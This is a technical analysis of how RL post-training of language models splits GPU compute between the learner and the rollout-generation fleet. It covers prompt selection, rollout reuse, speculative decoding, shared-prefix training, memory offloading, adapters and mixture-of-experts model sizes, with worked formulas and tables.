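Prompt selection also has to adapt as the model changes. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) reports that dynamic sampling wastes many rollouts on easy prompts as training goes on, while a filter based on past results goes out of date. Its proposed method checks each prompt against the current model without generating an answer, and it produced fewer tied groups than either alternative. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes storing prompts that recently gave mixed results and reusing them with new rollouts. This sharply reduced tied groups and sped up early learning, but final accuracy was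 about the same as with ordinary training.

The fleet can also test each prompt before generating a full group. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), it first generates a small pilot group for each prompt, then generates the remaining rollouts only for prompts with a suitable pass rate. The learner trains on both the pilot and the remaining rollouts. If half of all prompts are useless and a full group has 16 rollouts, including four in the pilot, the fleet discards four rollouts for every 16 it keeps. That is 20 per cent of the total, compared with 50 per cent if it generated a full group for every prompt.

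*Selective Rollout* (2026) proposes stopping a whole group once it looks likely to end in a tie. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, 39 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model's groups were tied. With c = 0.34, the learner accounts for 17 per cent of busy GPU time if those groups are dropped after they finish. Stopping them all halfway would raise its share to about 20 per cent if the predictions were always right.

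Oversampling doesn't have to waste rollouts either. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) requested 512 rollouts for each batch of 256 and stopped the rest when the first 256 finished. It saved the unfinished rollouts and resumed them in the next round, where the saved text made up about 40 per cent of the tokens. Generation throughput rose by 8 to 44 per cent, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Chen and colleagues' run on slime also resumed rollouts, but without their caches.

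### Training on a rollout more than once

Reusing rollouts raises the learner's share directly, because the learner works more while the fleet works the same. If the learner trains on each rollout it keeps m times, then

busy share = c·m(1 − d) / (c·m(1 − d) + 1)

With Yao and He's figures, using each rollout twice would raise the share from 20 to 33 per cent, and using it four times would raise it to 50. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates per batch, but each used different rollouts, so this was not reuse.

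Reusing rollouts is difficult because they become stale. *ReFlow* fills up to half of each batch with replayed rollouts, so each rollout is used at most twice on average. In its tests, replaying a fixed fraction from the previous step without other precautions slowed learning and lowered the final reward. The full method, which gives replayed rollouts half the normal weight and discards any more than one version old, reached about the same rewards as ordinary training.

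For an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, the learner's idle time fell from 56 to 16 per cent. Replay was only part of the cause, because the system also moves GPUs between the learner and the fleet during the run. Its headline throughput gain of up to 2.06 times counts every token the learner processes, including replayed ones, so it overstates the gain in learning. In the reward curves, which are better evidence, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a similar reward in substantially less time.

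Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, kept all the new rollouts in each batch and added old ones with large advantages. Their method outperformed ordinary GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks at three model sizes. It increases the learner's work per update but leaves the fleet's unchanged.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tests how long rollouts stay useful. The model generated eight answers to every prompt in a dataset before training, then trained only on those answers. The average score on five benchmarks was 44.2 with batches of 32 prompts and 1,259 updates, and 41.9 with batches of 256 prompts and 157 updates. Both runs trained on about 40,000 prompts, so the learner did about the same amount of work. The result supports using old rollouts, but it doesn't show that a second pass over the same ones would help.

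Reusing old rollouts is still rare. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes RL for language models as almost entirely based on fresh rollouts, which the learner uses for a few gradient steps and then discards. It adds that current methods of correcting for old data often make learning unstable. If reuse became standard, the learner's share could rise to a third or more in runs where it is now a fifth.

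### Learning without group comparisons

Tied groups are useless only because GRPO compares each rollout with its group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead proposes giving every correct rollout an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. A group of failures then pushes the model away from its failed answers, and the paper proves that, for small updates, this raises the chance that at least one of G new attempts succeeds. If Yao and He's run kept tied groups, its learner would use 25 per cent of the busy GPU time instead of 20, but it would spend much of the additional time on prompts that the model already solves.

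In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (SAO), the fleet generates only one rollout per prompt, so the learner can use each rollout as soon as it finishes, without waiting for the slowest member of a group. SAO uses a value model, as PPO does, instead of the group average.

SAO updates the value model twice for each update of the main model, which makes the learner's work much larger. With activation recomputation and a value model as large as the main one, training both models takes the equivalent of 13 forward passes per token, compared with nine for PPO and four for the main model alone. With Yao and He's ratio for the main model and no discards, the two learners would take about 52 per cent of the busy GPU time, with 36 points for the value model and 16 for the main model. These figures are slightly too high, because SAO saves some arithmetic by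 not updating the value model's attention layers. As with PPO, the two learners could in principle be at different sites, and the value model's learner, the larger one, would then need about a third of the GPU time.

The additional learner work seems to improve results. A model with 30 billion parameters solved 29.8 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, after SAO training and 27.0 per cent after GRPO with the same method of handling stale tokens. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 97.3 per cent after SAO and 93.5 per cent after GRPO. Replacing the value model with an average of each prompt's recent rewards removes nearly all the additional work, but it lowered the AIME score to 79.8 per cent. Updating the value model once instead of twice gave an AIME score of 95.0 per cent and would lower the two learners' combined share to about 43 per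 cent.

SAO has also been used at a larger scale, in the agentic RL training of GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters.

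## How rollout length and tool use change the share

Larger groups add whole rollouts, each of which takes about as much learner and fleet compute as before. Longer rollouts change the ratio of learner to fleet compute, and the direction depends on where the extra tokens come from. In single-turn reasoning, the model generates nearly all of them, and generation is the slowest work the fleet does. In multi-turn tool use, many of the tokens are file contents, test output and earlier turns. The fleet processes these with little compute and then keeps them in its cache, while the learner may process them in full several times.

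### Longer answers

To write one more token for every rollout in progress, an engine has to read the weights once and each rollout's KV cache once. With B rollouts in progress,

time per written token = (W / B + C) / memory bandwidth

where W is the size of the weights and C is the average size of a rollout's cache. Longer answers increase C. They also reduce B once the caches fill the memory, because the number of rollouts an engine can hold is roughly its cache space divided by their average length, as Chen and colleagues note. From that point, doubling the length of the answers doubles the time per token and quadruples the time per rollout, while the learner's work per rollout only about doubles.

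The next table applies this to the earlier example of a 13-billion-parameter model on an H100. It assumes that rollouts are spread evenly across all stages of completion, so the average cache is half its final size, and that a learner GPU trains on 2,000 tokens per second, which uses about a fifth of an H100's peak speed.

| Answer length (tokens) | Rollouts per GPU | Tokens written per second per GPU | Learner's balanced share |
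|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 16 | 670 | 25% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 335 | 14% |
| 32,768 | 4 | 168 | 8% |

The fall is this steep only when cache memory is the limit. This model's caches hold about 66,000 tokens per GPU. Yao and He's engines hold about 1.4 million per GPU, partly because their GPUs have more memory and partly because three quarters of their model's layers use a form of attention whose stored data doesn't grow with the text. Very long rollouts slow the learner too. Reflection AI's figures for Beam imply that its learner took about 1.8 times as long per token at 512,000 tokens as at 32,000.

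INTELLECT-2 comes closest to testing the effect of rollout length in a real run. Jaghouar and colleagues wrote a target reasoning length into each prompt, from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens in one experiment and from 2,000 to 10,000 in the other. The average target rose from 2,500 to 6,000 tokens. A verified batch took about 22 minutes with the short targets and 29 with the long ones, while the learner's time hardly changed. Taken at face value, these timings imply that a learner with 20 per cent of the hardware in the first experiment would need only about 15 per cent in the second.

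The size of this effect is unreliable, though. The learner packed rollouts end to end, so its time should increase with the number of tokens in the batch, but it did not rise. The model also never learned to follow its length targets closely. Answers therefore probably grew much less than the targets did, and some of the extra seven minutes may come from changes in the pool of volunteers' machines.

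Rollout length can also change within a run. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on mathematics. Generation time rose sharply over roughly the first 100 updates as the model moved from short answers to long chains of reasoning. A split that suits the start of such a run will leave the generation fleet too small later.

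### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, in which the main model checks a draft model's guesses, works against the effect of long answers. Its rule for rejecting guesses leaves the distribution of the text unchanged. If the learner's share is s and generation becomes g times faster, the new share is

g·s / (g·s + 1 − s)

Iso and colleagues ran synchronous training on 32 GPUs with and without it, starting once from the base model and once from a model that could already reason. The learner times below include the time spent recomputing log-probabilities.

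| Starting model | Decoding | Generation (s) | Learner (s) | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 100.0 | 49.1 | 33% |
| Base | Speculative | 56.6 | 48.6 | 46% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 133.6 | 49.3 | 27% |
| Reasoning | Speculative | 87.0 | 48.6 | 36% |

Test accuracy followed the same path with or without speculative decoding. In asynchronous training with 12 machines generating rollouts and four training, speculative decoding cut the learner's wait for rollouts from 10.4 seconds per step to 0.6. Once the wait is that short, faster generation mainly lets a developer use fewer rollout machines.

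The speed-up depends heavily on how many guesses are made at a time and how they are made. Three guesses at a time worked best. With five, the reasoning model generated more slowly than with ordinary decoding, because checking the extra guesses took more time than the accepted ones saved. A method that guesses by matching short strings of words, without a draft model, took 1.4 to 2 times as long as ordinary decoding. A draft model trained on general chat sped up the reasoning model by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.53 for one trained on answers to mathematics problems.

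Draft models can also go out of date as the main model learns. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, the main model accepts fewer guesses after large updates and when training is asynchronous. Yao and He don't update their draft component during RL and expect that its acceptance rate may decay over a long run. Iso and colleagues updated theirs during training, which helped the chat-trained draft model (from 1.51 to 1.63 on the base model) but made no difference to the one that already matched the task.

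For larger models there are only projections. In Iso and colleagues' simulation of a 235-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs, generation ran 2.72 times as fast and the whole step 1.70 times as fast. These speedups imply that the share of step time spent on everything other than generation would rise from 35 to 59 per cent. Iso and colleagues present the simulated speeds as upper limits.

Speculative decoding doesn't speed up prefill, so it offers less to agents that read a great deal and write little.

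### Text that the learner processes again

An agent's rollout alternates between text the model writes and text returned by tools. An inference engine can reuse stored results for earlier text through its KV cache, but the learner can't. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) explains that gradients from later tokens flow back through the earlier text those tokens depend on, and reusing a stored result would lose that contribution.

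Zhang and colleagues measured the repetition on τ²-bench, in which an agent uses tools while talking to a simulated user. The training sequences contained 9.43 times as many tokens as remained after merging shared openings into a tree, so an ordinary learner processed each distinct token more than nine times on average.

Their system, AReaL-DTA, works through the tree one branch at a time:

1. It runs the forward pass over a shared opening once and keeps the result in memory.
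2. It extends this to the end of one rollout, computes the gradient for the part that only this rollout uses, and frees that memory.
3. It moves to the next rollout with the same opening, adding up the gradients that flow back into the shared part.
4. When no rollout still needs the opening, it runs the backward pass over that part once.

Zhang and colleagues' method keeps only one path through the tree in memory at a time. It was 1.52 to 1.70 times as fast as the alternative, which packs the whole tree into a single pass and uses a mask to hide unrelated branches. Large trees don't fit in memory when packed this way.

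The method changed the result of the sweep described earlier, which tried every split of eight GPUs. The table gives the best split for each model with and without the method.

| Model | Learner processes shared text | Best split (rollout : learner) | Learner's share | Thousand tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Every time | 2 : 6 | 75% | 52.1 |
| 1.7B | Once | 5 : 3 | 38% | 66.7 |
| 8B | Every time | 2 : 6 | 75% | 22.6 |
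| 8B | Once | 5 : 3 | 38% | 51.4 |

The learner's share halved with no change to the model, the task or the hardware. Most of the throughput gain for the 8-billion-parameter model came from changing the GPU split. With the new learner and the old 2:6 split, throughput would have been 27,500 tokens per second, only a fifth higher than before.

Few workloads repeat as much text as this one. When Zhang and colleagues dropped every sequence that a longer one fully contained, the ratio fell from 9.43 to 5.56. When they also removed the system prompt, the instructions that open every rollout, it fell to 1.42. The largest source of repetition was therefore the long system prompt, which preceded short conversations averaging about 1,600 tokens. A coding agent whose rollouts run to tens of thousands of tokens would gain much less from sharing the system prompt. Single-turn mathematics has almost nothing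 to share, with a ratio of 1.09 on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and 1.008 on AIME problems. On GSM8K, the tree method slowed the learner for all but the largest of four models.

### One sequence, or one for every turn

For long agent rollouts, the bigger question is whether the learner receives each rollout as one sequence or as many. According to *Sequence Extension*, part of Thinking Machines' documentation for its training service, turns can merge into one training sequence if each turn's input begins with the exact text of everything before it. Software that only adds to the conversation meets this condition. If the software deletes the model's earlier reasoning from the history, as the Thinking Machines library does by default for Qwen3 models, each turn becomes a separate training sequence with its own copy of the history.

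For a rollout with n turns of equal length, using a separate sequence for each turn takes (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as merging them into one, or 10.5 times as many for 20 turns. Yao and He avoid these extra tokens by capping a rollout's whole context at 131,072 tokens, the length of a training sequence, so every rollout fits in one. Their learner processes 1.6 tokens for each token the fleet generates. If their rollouts had 20 turns and each turn were a separate sequence, it would process about 17, and the busy share would rise from about 20 per cent to about 70, provided the engines' caches worked as before.

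Merging is correct only if the model saw the merged text. *RTPO* (2026) describes agents that generate each turn from a shortened or summarised history, while the learner scores the same tokens using the full history. The probabilities then don't match, which makes training unstable. According to *AgentJet* (2026), a learner that treats each rollout as one flat sequence either credits the wrong turns for the reward or repeats computation on the same text.

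Developers have several ways to keep shortened histories without paying for every turn:

- Thinking Machines suggests deleting old reasoning only every ten turns or so. A rollout of 20 turns then becomes two sequences, which together hold at most 1.5 times the text of one. Qwen-CUA's overlapping slices, one for every ten turns, are a similar compromise.
- *KAT-Coder Technical Report* describes merging an agent's branching histories into a tree, as Zhang and colleagues do, but packing the branches into one batch with a mask.
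- Goru, Mehta and Jain, in *One-Pass to Reason*, duplicate the response tokens inside a single sequence and use a mask to control which copy each later token can see. They prove that the loss is identical to that of separate passes. They developed this for fine-tuning on existing conversations, but the same problem arises in RL.

### What the fleet does besides writing

The fleet can have many input tokens to process even when the cache hit rate is high. Beam's engines found more than 94 per cent of their input tokens in the cache, but through much of the run they still processed more uncached tokens than they generated. This happens because every turn resubmits the whole history. A rollout that grows steadily to 60,000 tokens over 50 turns submits about 1.5 million input tokens. If 6 per cent of those miss the cache, the engines must process about 90,000 tokens, more than the whole rollout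 contains.

Weight updates increase the number of tokens that engines must read, or prefill. When Beam's engines load new weights, an unfinished turn continues with its old cache, but at the next turn the engine recomputes the full history with the new weights. Prime Intellect's software lets rollouts in progress keep their caches, which avoids the extra reading but mixes data from several versions of the weights. Prime Intellect reports that some combinations of model and task need as many as four prefilled tokens for each token written.

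Prefilling each of those tokens takes one forward pass, a quarter of the work the learner does per token when it recomputes activations. If prefill ran as efficiently as Yao and He's learner, a GPU would prefill about 19,000 tokens per second, compared with the 710 that each of their rollout GPUs generated. At those rates, prefilling four tokens for every token generated would add only about 15 per cent to the fleet's time.

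In practice, prefill and decoding interfere with each other, which slows rollouts more than this estimate suggests. A long prefill holds up decoding for the other rollouts on the same GPUs, so turns finish late and in bunches. Prime Intellect therefore recommends separate prefill and decode workers. Chen and colleagues used them for GLM-5, with 32 GPUs for each in every 64-GPU engine. Half of the GPUs is far more than the 15 per cent estimated for prefill, so either the run recomputed a great deal of history or the prefill GPUs were often idle. Reflection AI kept prefill and decoding on the same engines and scheduled prefills in waves, decoding without interruption between them. None of them reports how much throughput this gained, but any gain would let a smaller rollout fleet supply the same learner and so raise the learner's share.

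A rollout that is waiting for a sandbox takes up memory but needs no arithmetic. About a third of Yao and He's rollouts were waiting for a command at any moment, and these mostly kept their caches in memory. An engine can use the idle arithmetic capacity by running more rollouts until its cache space is full. When Yao and He replayed recorded rollouts on engines of two GPUs, throughput peaked at 985 tokens per second per GPU with 10.5 rollouts per GPU. It fell to 771 with 26 rollouts per GPU, as the engines evicted caches and had to recompute them. Engines of four GPUs, which have much more cache space per GPU, reached 1,091 at that load.

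Some developers move idle caches to ordinary memory or disk, which leaves room for more active rollouts. Slow tools then make each rollout longer but don't necessarily lower the learner's share much.

### Memory and staleness

Rollout length also determines how many learner GPUs must share a sequence. Even with activation recomputation, a rollout of 131,072 tokens in Yao and He's learner would need about 129 GB on one GPU, before counting weights or gradients, and their GPUs have about 192 GB. They therefore use context parallelism to split each rollout across four GPUs. A rollout four times as long would need 16 GPUs to keep the same amount on each.

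Splitting a rollout across more GPUs makes each GPU less efficient. With eight GPUs per rollout instead of four, Yao and He's learner processed about a fifth fewer tokens per second per GPU, because each pass has fixed overhead and each GPU handles fewer tokens. Longer rollouts therefore raise the learner's GPU time per token, though by much less than repeated text can.

Rollout length alone doesn't predict how much memory a learner needs. Some of Beam's rollouts stayed within the length limit but sent most of their tokens to a few experts, and the GPUs holding those experts ran out of memory. A careful developer leaves spare memory for such cases, which can make the learner larger than it needs to be for speed alone.

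Staleness also grows with rollout length, because the slowest rollouts span more updates. In Chen and colleagues' run on verl, one rollout took 7,500 seconds. With updates every five minutes, as in Prime Intellect's GLM-5 run, it would be 25 updates old on arrival, beyond the limit of 16 that Chen and colleagues set in other experiments. Adding rollout GPUs reduces this staleness only if each GPU then holds fewer rollouts and generates each one faster.

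The developer's response affects the share:

- Discarding stale rollouts wastes the fleet's work on its longest and most expensive rollouts, which lowers the learner's share.
- Running fewer rollouts on each GPU makes them finish sooner but decodes less efficiently, which also lowers it.
- Using larger batches makes each update take longer, so the same rollout is fewer updates old. Both sides do more work per update, and the share stays the same.

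In Beam's run, the largest part of the staleness came from rollouts in the same group running under different versions of the weights. A group can't reach the learner until its last member is ready, so the variation in rollout length within a group matters as well as the average length.

### Reading a workload's token profile

These effects fit into one estimate if a developer counts three quantities for an average rollout: G, the tokens the model writes; F, the input tokens the fleet has to read because they are not in its cache; and T, the tokens the learner processes, counting every repetition. With g, f and t as the speeds for each in tokens per second per GPU,

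learner's share = (T / t) / (T / t + G / g + F / f)

In Yao and He's run, for example, writing a token took about six times as much GPU time as training on one, excluding the estimated time the fleet spent reading. Reading a token takes perhaps a quarter as much time as training on it. Training's share of GPU time is then about T / (T + 6G + F/4), where T is the number of tokens trained on, G the number written and F the number read. The table applies this formula to invented but plausible rollouts.

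| Workload | Written (G) | Read by the fleet (F) | Processed by the learner (T) | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one long answer | 8,000 | 200 | 8,200 | 15% |
| Coding agent, one sequence per rollout | 20,000 | 60,000 | 32,000 | 19% |
| Agent with long tool output, one sequence | 12,000 | 48,000 | 60,000 | 42% |
| The same agent, 20 turns as separate sequences | 12,000 | 48,000 | 630,000 | 88% |
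| The same, with no cache reuse in the fleet | 12,000 | 618,000 | 630,000 | 74% |

The most informative ratio is T/G, the number of tokens the learner processes for each token the model writes. When T/G is near one, as in single-turn reasoning, the learner needs about a seventh of the GPUs at these speeds, and less if long answers fill the engines' memory. When T/G is about six, the learner needs nearly half. Above that, a developer who wants to spread the run beyond one cluster should first look for repeated text in the learner's batches, because removing it shrinks the part of the run that has to stay on the fast network without losing any training data.

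The sixfold ratio of training speed to rollout generation speed is specific to one model and one well-tuned system. Estimates for another run should use that run's own ratio, measured at the rollout lengths the model reaches late in training.

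## How model size sets a minimum learner

A learner's GPUs must hold the whole model and everything needed to train it, which sets a minimum size even when the token formula gives a smaller one, such as half a GPU. The smallest set of GPUs that can do this is called a model replica. A developer can add replicas to train faster but can't train with less than one.

### What one model replica holds

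Most of a replica's memory goes to its training state, the numbers it keeps for every weight. Trainers usually store each number in 32 bits (four bytes), because many RL updates are too small to change a 16-bit weight. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one running average. Sign-SGD uses only the sign of the gradient and keeps none.

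| Bytes kept for each weight | AdamW | Muon | Sign-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Its gradient | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Running averages | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The next table multiplies these totals by three model sizes and shows how many eight-GPU machines the training state would fill. The first number in each pair is for AdamW and the second for Muon.

| Parameters | Training state | H100 machines (0.64 TB) | H200 machines (1.13 TB) | B200 machines (1.54 TB) |
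|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 0.51 / 0.38 TB | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 125 billion | 2.0 / 1.5 TB | 4 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| 800 billion | 12.8 / 9.6 TB | 20 / 15 | 12 / 9 | 9 / 7 |

A working learner needs more than this. With Muon, the 125-billion-parameter model would leave less than 5 GB free on each GPU of a B200 machine. That is too little for training because the GPUs also need room for the layers they gather from each other and for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. Even with activation recomputation, the learner keeps the input to every layer for every token. Yao and He's model has 48 layers and represents each token as 10,240 numbers, so at two bytes per number, a rollout of 131,072 tokens needs the 129 GB mentioned earlier. The same calculation with Beam's dimensions gives 70 GB.

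These additions can be large even for a small model. The training state of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB on each of eight GPUs, but hebiao064's *Efficient RL Training* reports a measured peak of about 48 GB per GPU with the verl library.

### GLM-5 on 28 machines

Prime Intellect trained GLM-5 on programming tasks with 28 H200 machines (224 GPUs), including the rollout fleet. Simple layer-by-layer gathering would not have worked, because it takes about 80 GB per GPU for a model this size. Even if the learner used all 224 GPUs, the AdamW state would take another 57 GB on each, leaving about 4 GB of an H200's 141 GB for everything else.

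The run therefore used expert and context parallelism as well. For rollouts of about 128,000 tokens, Prime Intellect recommends splitting each rollout across two or four GPUs and advises against using more than eight, the number in one machine.

Prime Intellect's account of the run gives only the total number of machines, 28. If the learner had kept its whole AdamW state on GPUs, it would have needed at least 12 of them, or 43 per cent. It probably used fewer. In a later test of weight delivery, described in Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026), the learner for a model of the same size ran on eight H200 machines, which would be 29 per cent of the 28. Those eight machines hold only 9 TB of GPU memory, so a learner using AdamW would have to keep part of its state elsewhere.

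Memory also helps to explain why the learner had such a large share of the GPUs in Chen and colleagues' GLM-5 run. The learner and the fleet had 128 GPUs each, and the learner waited 74 per cent of the time, so it did only about 33 GPUs' worth of work. But 33 GPUs with an H200's memory hold 4.7 TB, and the weights and gradients alone take 6.4 TB.

A replica can also be larger than its training state requires. In vLLM's *GLM-5.2 744B-A40B with 256xH100*, a recommended setup for a model with 744 billion parameters, all 256 GPUs form one replica. They divide the work by layer, within each layer and along the rollout. The AdamW state takes up about 12 TB of their combined 20.5 TB of memory, and the same GPUs alternate between training and generating rollouts.

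### Keeping part of the state in ordinary memory

GPU machines also have ordinary memory, called host memory, and often have more of it than GPU memory. Each of Yao and He's machines has about 2 TB of host memory and 1.5 TB of GPU memory across its eight GPUs. Offloading moves part of the training state to host memory, but the data must then be copied back and forth over a slower connection.

The optimizer's running averages are the easiest part to move off the GPUs because the learner needs them only once per update. An RL update usually includes many forward and backward passes, so copying the averages once adds little to the total time. Prime Intellect describes the slowdown as barely noticeable in RL, and its software now offloads the averages by default. This halves the AdamW state that stays on the GPUs and, for an 800-billion-parameter model, reduces the minimum from 12 H200 machines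 to six.

Moving activations slows training more because every pass uses them. Prime Intellect reports that offloading them lowers peak memory by 30 to 40 per cent in some cases and slows training by about 3 to 5 per cent. In PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026), offloading reduced throughput by less than 1 per cent when it saved a tenth of peak memory, but by 20 per cent when it saved 33 to 38 per cent.

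A learner can also offload its weights and gradients to host memory, which lowers the minimum further. verl's *Training DeepSeek 671b* describes a standard setup for DeepSeek-V3 with 512 H20 GPUs. Full offloading reduces this to as few as 96, with 1.6 TB of host memory per machine. The larger setup was probably also chosen for speed, so the difference overstates the reduction from offloading alone. Prime Intellect warns that full offloading makes training significantly slower and advises against it in most cases.

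Offloading therefore reduces the GPU memory the learner needs but slows it down. The slowdown matters little when the learner would otherwise wait for rollouts. If the learner is already slower than rollout generation, the developer has to add learner GPUs to make up the lost speed, which cancels some of the saving.

### Fitting a 125-billion-parameter learner on one machine

Yao and He's coding run shows how much that exchange depends on software. Their learner was one machine with eight B200s, which had too little GPU memory for the training state, so they kept most of it in host memory. They planned for 129 billion parameters, slightly more than the model's total. AdamW would have needed 2.06 TB, plus 0.10 TB for the frozen lookup table. That total of 2.16 TB was more than the 2.08 TB the machine had available. With Muon, the total was 1.65 TB.

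The first full-size version of the learner processed about 395 tokens per second per GPU, and the final one processed 4,438. The table lists the improvements in order, but it isn't a controlled comparison because the batch size and other settings also changed.

| Version of the learner | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|
| First version, 32,000-token sequences | 395 |
| 131,000-token sequences, each split across four GPUs | 426 |
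| Host memory reserved for fast copying | 516 |
| Expert gradients kept on the GPUs between passes | 1,368–1,571 |
| New code for the model's sparse attention | 2,297–2,333 |
| Faster expert code and better balance between GPUs | 2,878–3,090 |
| First two layers frozen | 3,233–3,277 |
| Further changes to copying and GPU code | 4,438 |

Keeping the expert gradients on the GPUs sped up the learner the most. Before this change, each pass took about 51 seconds, of which only eight were computation. After every pass, each GPU copied about 63 GB of gradients to host memory at 1.8 GB per second. Yao and He changed the software to add up the expert gradients on the GPUs and copy them once per update. This needed about 60 GB of memory on each GPU but made the learner 2.4 to 2.7 times as fast.

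Host memory was still scarce after the learner fit. Each batch includes a record of which experts each token used, about 37 GB in total, and early versions held several copies of it. Yao and He removed the extra copies and moved the program that manages the rollouts to a rollout machine, where it used around 190 GB.

Yao and He also estimate how many learner machines the run would have needed without their improvements. They multiply the learner's 1,013 seconds of work per update by 7.4 and 10.4, the two speed ratios from their tests. Finishing this larger amount of work in the original 1,013 seconds would take 8 to 11 learner machines. With the same three rollout machines, the learner would then use 73 to 79 per cent of the GPUs instead of 25 per cent. They call the estimate illustrative, and it depends on speed growing in proportion to the number of machines.

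The estimate is probably too high, because the learner has the whole 1,344-second iteration to finish, not just 1,013 seconds. Finishing in 1,344 seconds would take six to eight machines, or 67 to 73 per cent of the GPUs.

The other reason is that extra machines add memory. Across four B200 machines, the whole AdamW state would take about 65 GB of each GPU's 192 GB, so it could probably stay on the GPUs, which would remove most of the slow copying. In Yao and He's test on an eight-layer version of the model, most of the gain came from changes to copying, which gave a speedup of about four times. Faster GPU code added a factor of about 1.8, which four machines could easily make up for. With four learner machines and three rollout machines, the learner would use 57 per cent of the GPUs. Ordinary software would still more than double the learner's share, but much of the increase would come from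 needing enough memory to hold the model.

### Frozen layers and adapters

A learner needs no gradient or running averages for a weight it doesn't train. The frozen 51-billion-parameter lookup table in Yao and He's model takes about 0.1 TB, but it would take 0.8 TB if the learner trained it with AdamW.

Freezing the layers closest to the input also saves time, because the backward pass can stop before it reaches them. When Yao and He froze the first two of 48 layers, the learner's arithmetic fell by only about 3 per cent, but throughput rose by about 10 per cent and the learner needed about 40 GB less host memory.

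Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights, adds a pair of much smaller matrices, called an adapter, next to each large weight matrix, and trains only the adapters. An adapter's size depends on its rank, the length of each small matrix's shorter side. *LoRAFusion* (2025) gives the training state of an n-by-k matrix as 16nk bytes with ordinary training and 2nk + 32r(n + k) bytes with an adapter of rank r. For a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix and a rank of 64, that is 73 MB instead of 419 MB. As the rank falls, the saving approaches a factor of eight.

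Storing the frozen weights in four bits saves even more memory. In Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground*, the learner for a 744-billion-parameter model ran on one machine with eight B200s, and a second machine generated the rollouts. Ordinary training with AdamW would need eight such machines for the training state alone.

The four-bit weights first took 110 GB per GPU, twice what Patronus AI expected, because the software stored two copies of each matrix, one laid out by rows for the forward pass and one by columns for the backward pass. In the four-bit format, every block of 16 neighbouring numbers shares a scale, so the row copy doesn't work for columns. Patronus AI deleted the column copy, which cut the weights to 56 GB per GPU. The backward pass is now slower because it rebuilds the column layout each time.

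Adapters also work on larger models. LMSYS (2026) reports adapter training on the four-bit weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, with the learner and the rollouts on the same GPUs. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 43.3 to 76.7 per cent in 12 hours. Training all the weights with AdamW would have required about 45 TB of training state. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model whose four-bit weights take about 18 GB, which leaves room for the rollouts on the same 80 GB GPU.

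An adapter reduces the learner's arithmetic as well as its memory use. Because the original weights are frozen, the learner skips nearly all of the arithmetic for their gradients, so a gradient pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes instead of three. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives a matching figure of about 67 per cent of the compute. With activation recomputation, a gradient pass falls from the equivalent of four forward passes to three. If Yao and He's learner did a quarter less work, its busy share would fall from 20 to about 16 per cent.

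The main question is whether training an adapter works as well as training the full model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters matched full training in RL even at small ranks. In *SRPO* (2026), a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8 per cent of full training's accuracy on AIME 2024 with 1.3 per cent of the trainable parameters. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls adapters surprisingly competitive in RL, though the models it names have only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

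*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, however, compared more than 12 methods for training a small part of a model with RL. It found that several modified adapters consistently did better than standard LoRA, and that adapters needed a minimum capacity to learn well. Adapters therefore look good enough for many RL runs, but there is little evidence that they can replace full training in the longest runs of the largest models.

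Adapters also make it easier to move the fleet away from the learner. According to Prime Intellect's software documentation page *Advanced*, a learner that trains an adapter sends out only the adapter after each update.

### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of parameters determines the learner's minimum size, because the learner has to hold every expert. The number of active parameters determines most of the arithmetic per token. The table assumes AdamW and activation recomputation, at eight operations per active parameter.

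| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training state | Operations per trained token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without experts | 32 billion | 32 billion | 0.5 TB | 256 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 6 billion | 2.0 TB | 48 billion |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 5.7 TB | 256 billion |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 11.9 TB | 320 billion |

GLM-4.5 needs about the same arithmetic per token as the dense model but 11 times the memory. THUDM's *GLM-4.5 with 64xH100*, a setup for the slime library, uses GPUs with 5.1 TB of memory in total, which is too little to hold the whole AdamW state.

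Doubling the active parameters roughly doubles the work of both the learner and the fleet, so the learner's share of the work barely changes. Doubling only the total parameters leaves the amount of arithmetic about the same but doubles the minimum size of the learner. The engines also have to hold every expert, but they need far fewer bytes for each weight. In LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026), four-bit weights let a model of about 1 TB generate rollouts on a single machine. The fleet can therefore grow one machine at a time, whereas the learner for such a model may need at least six or 12 machines.

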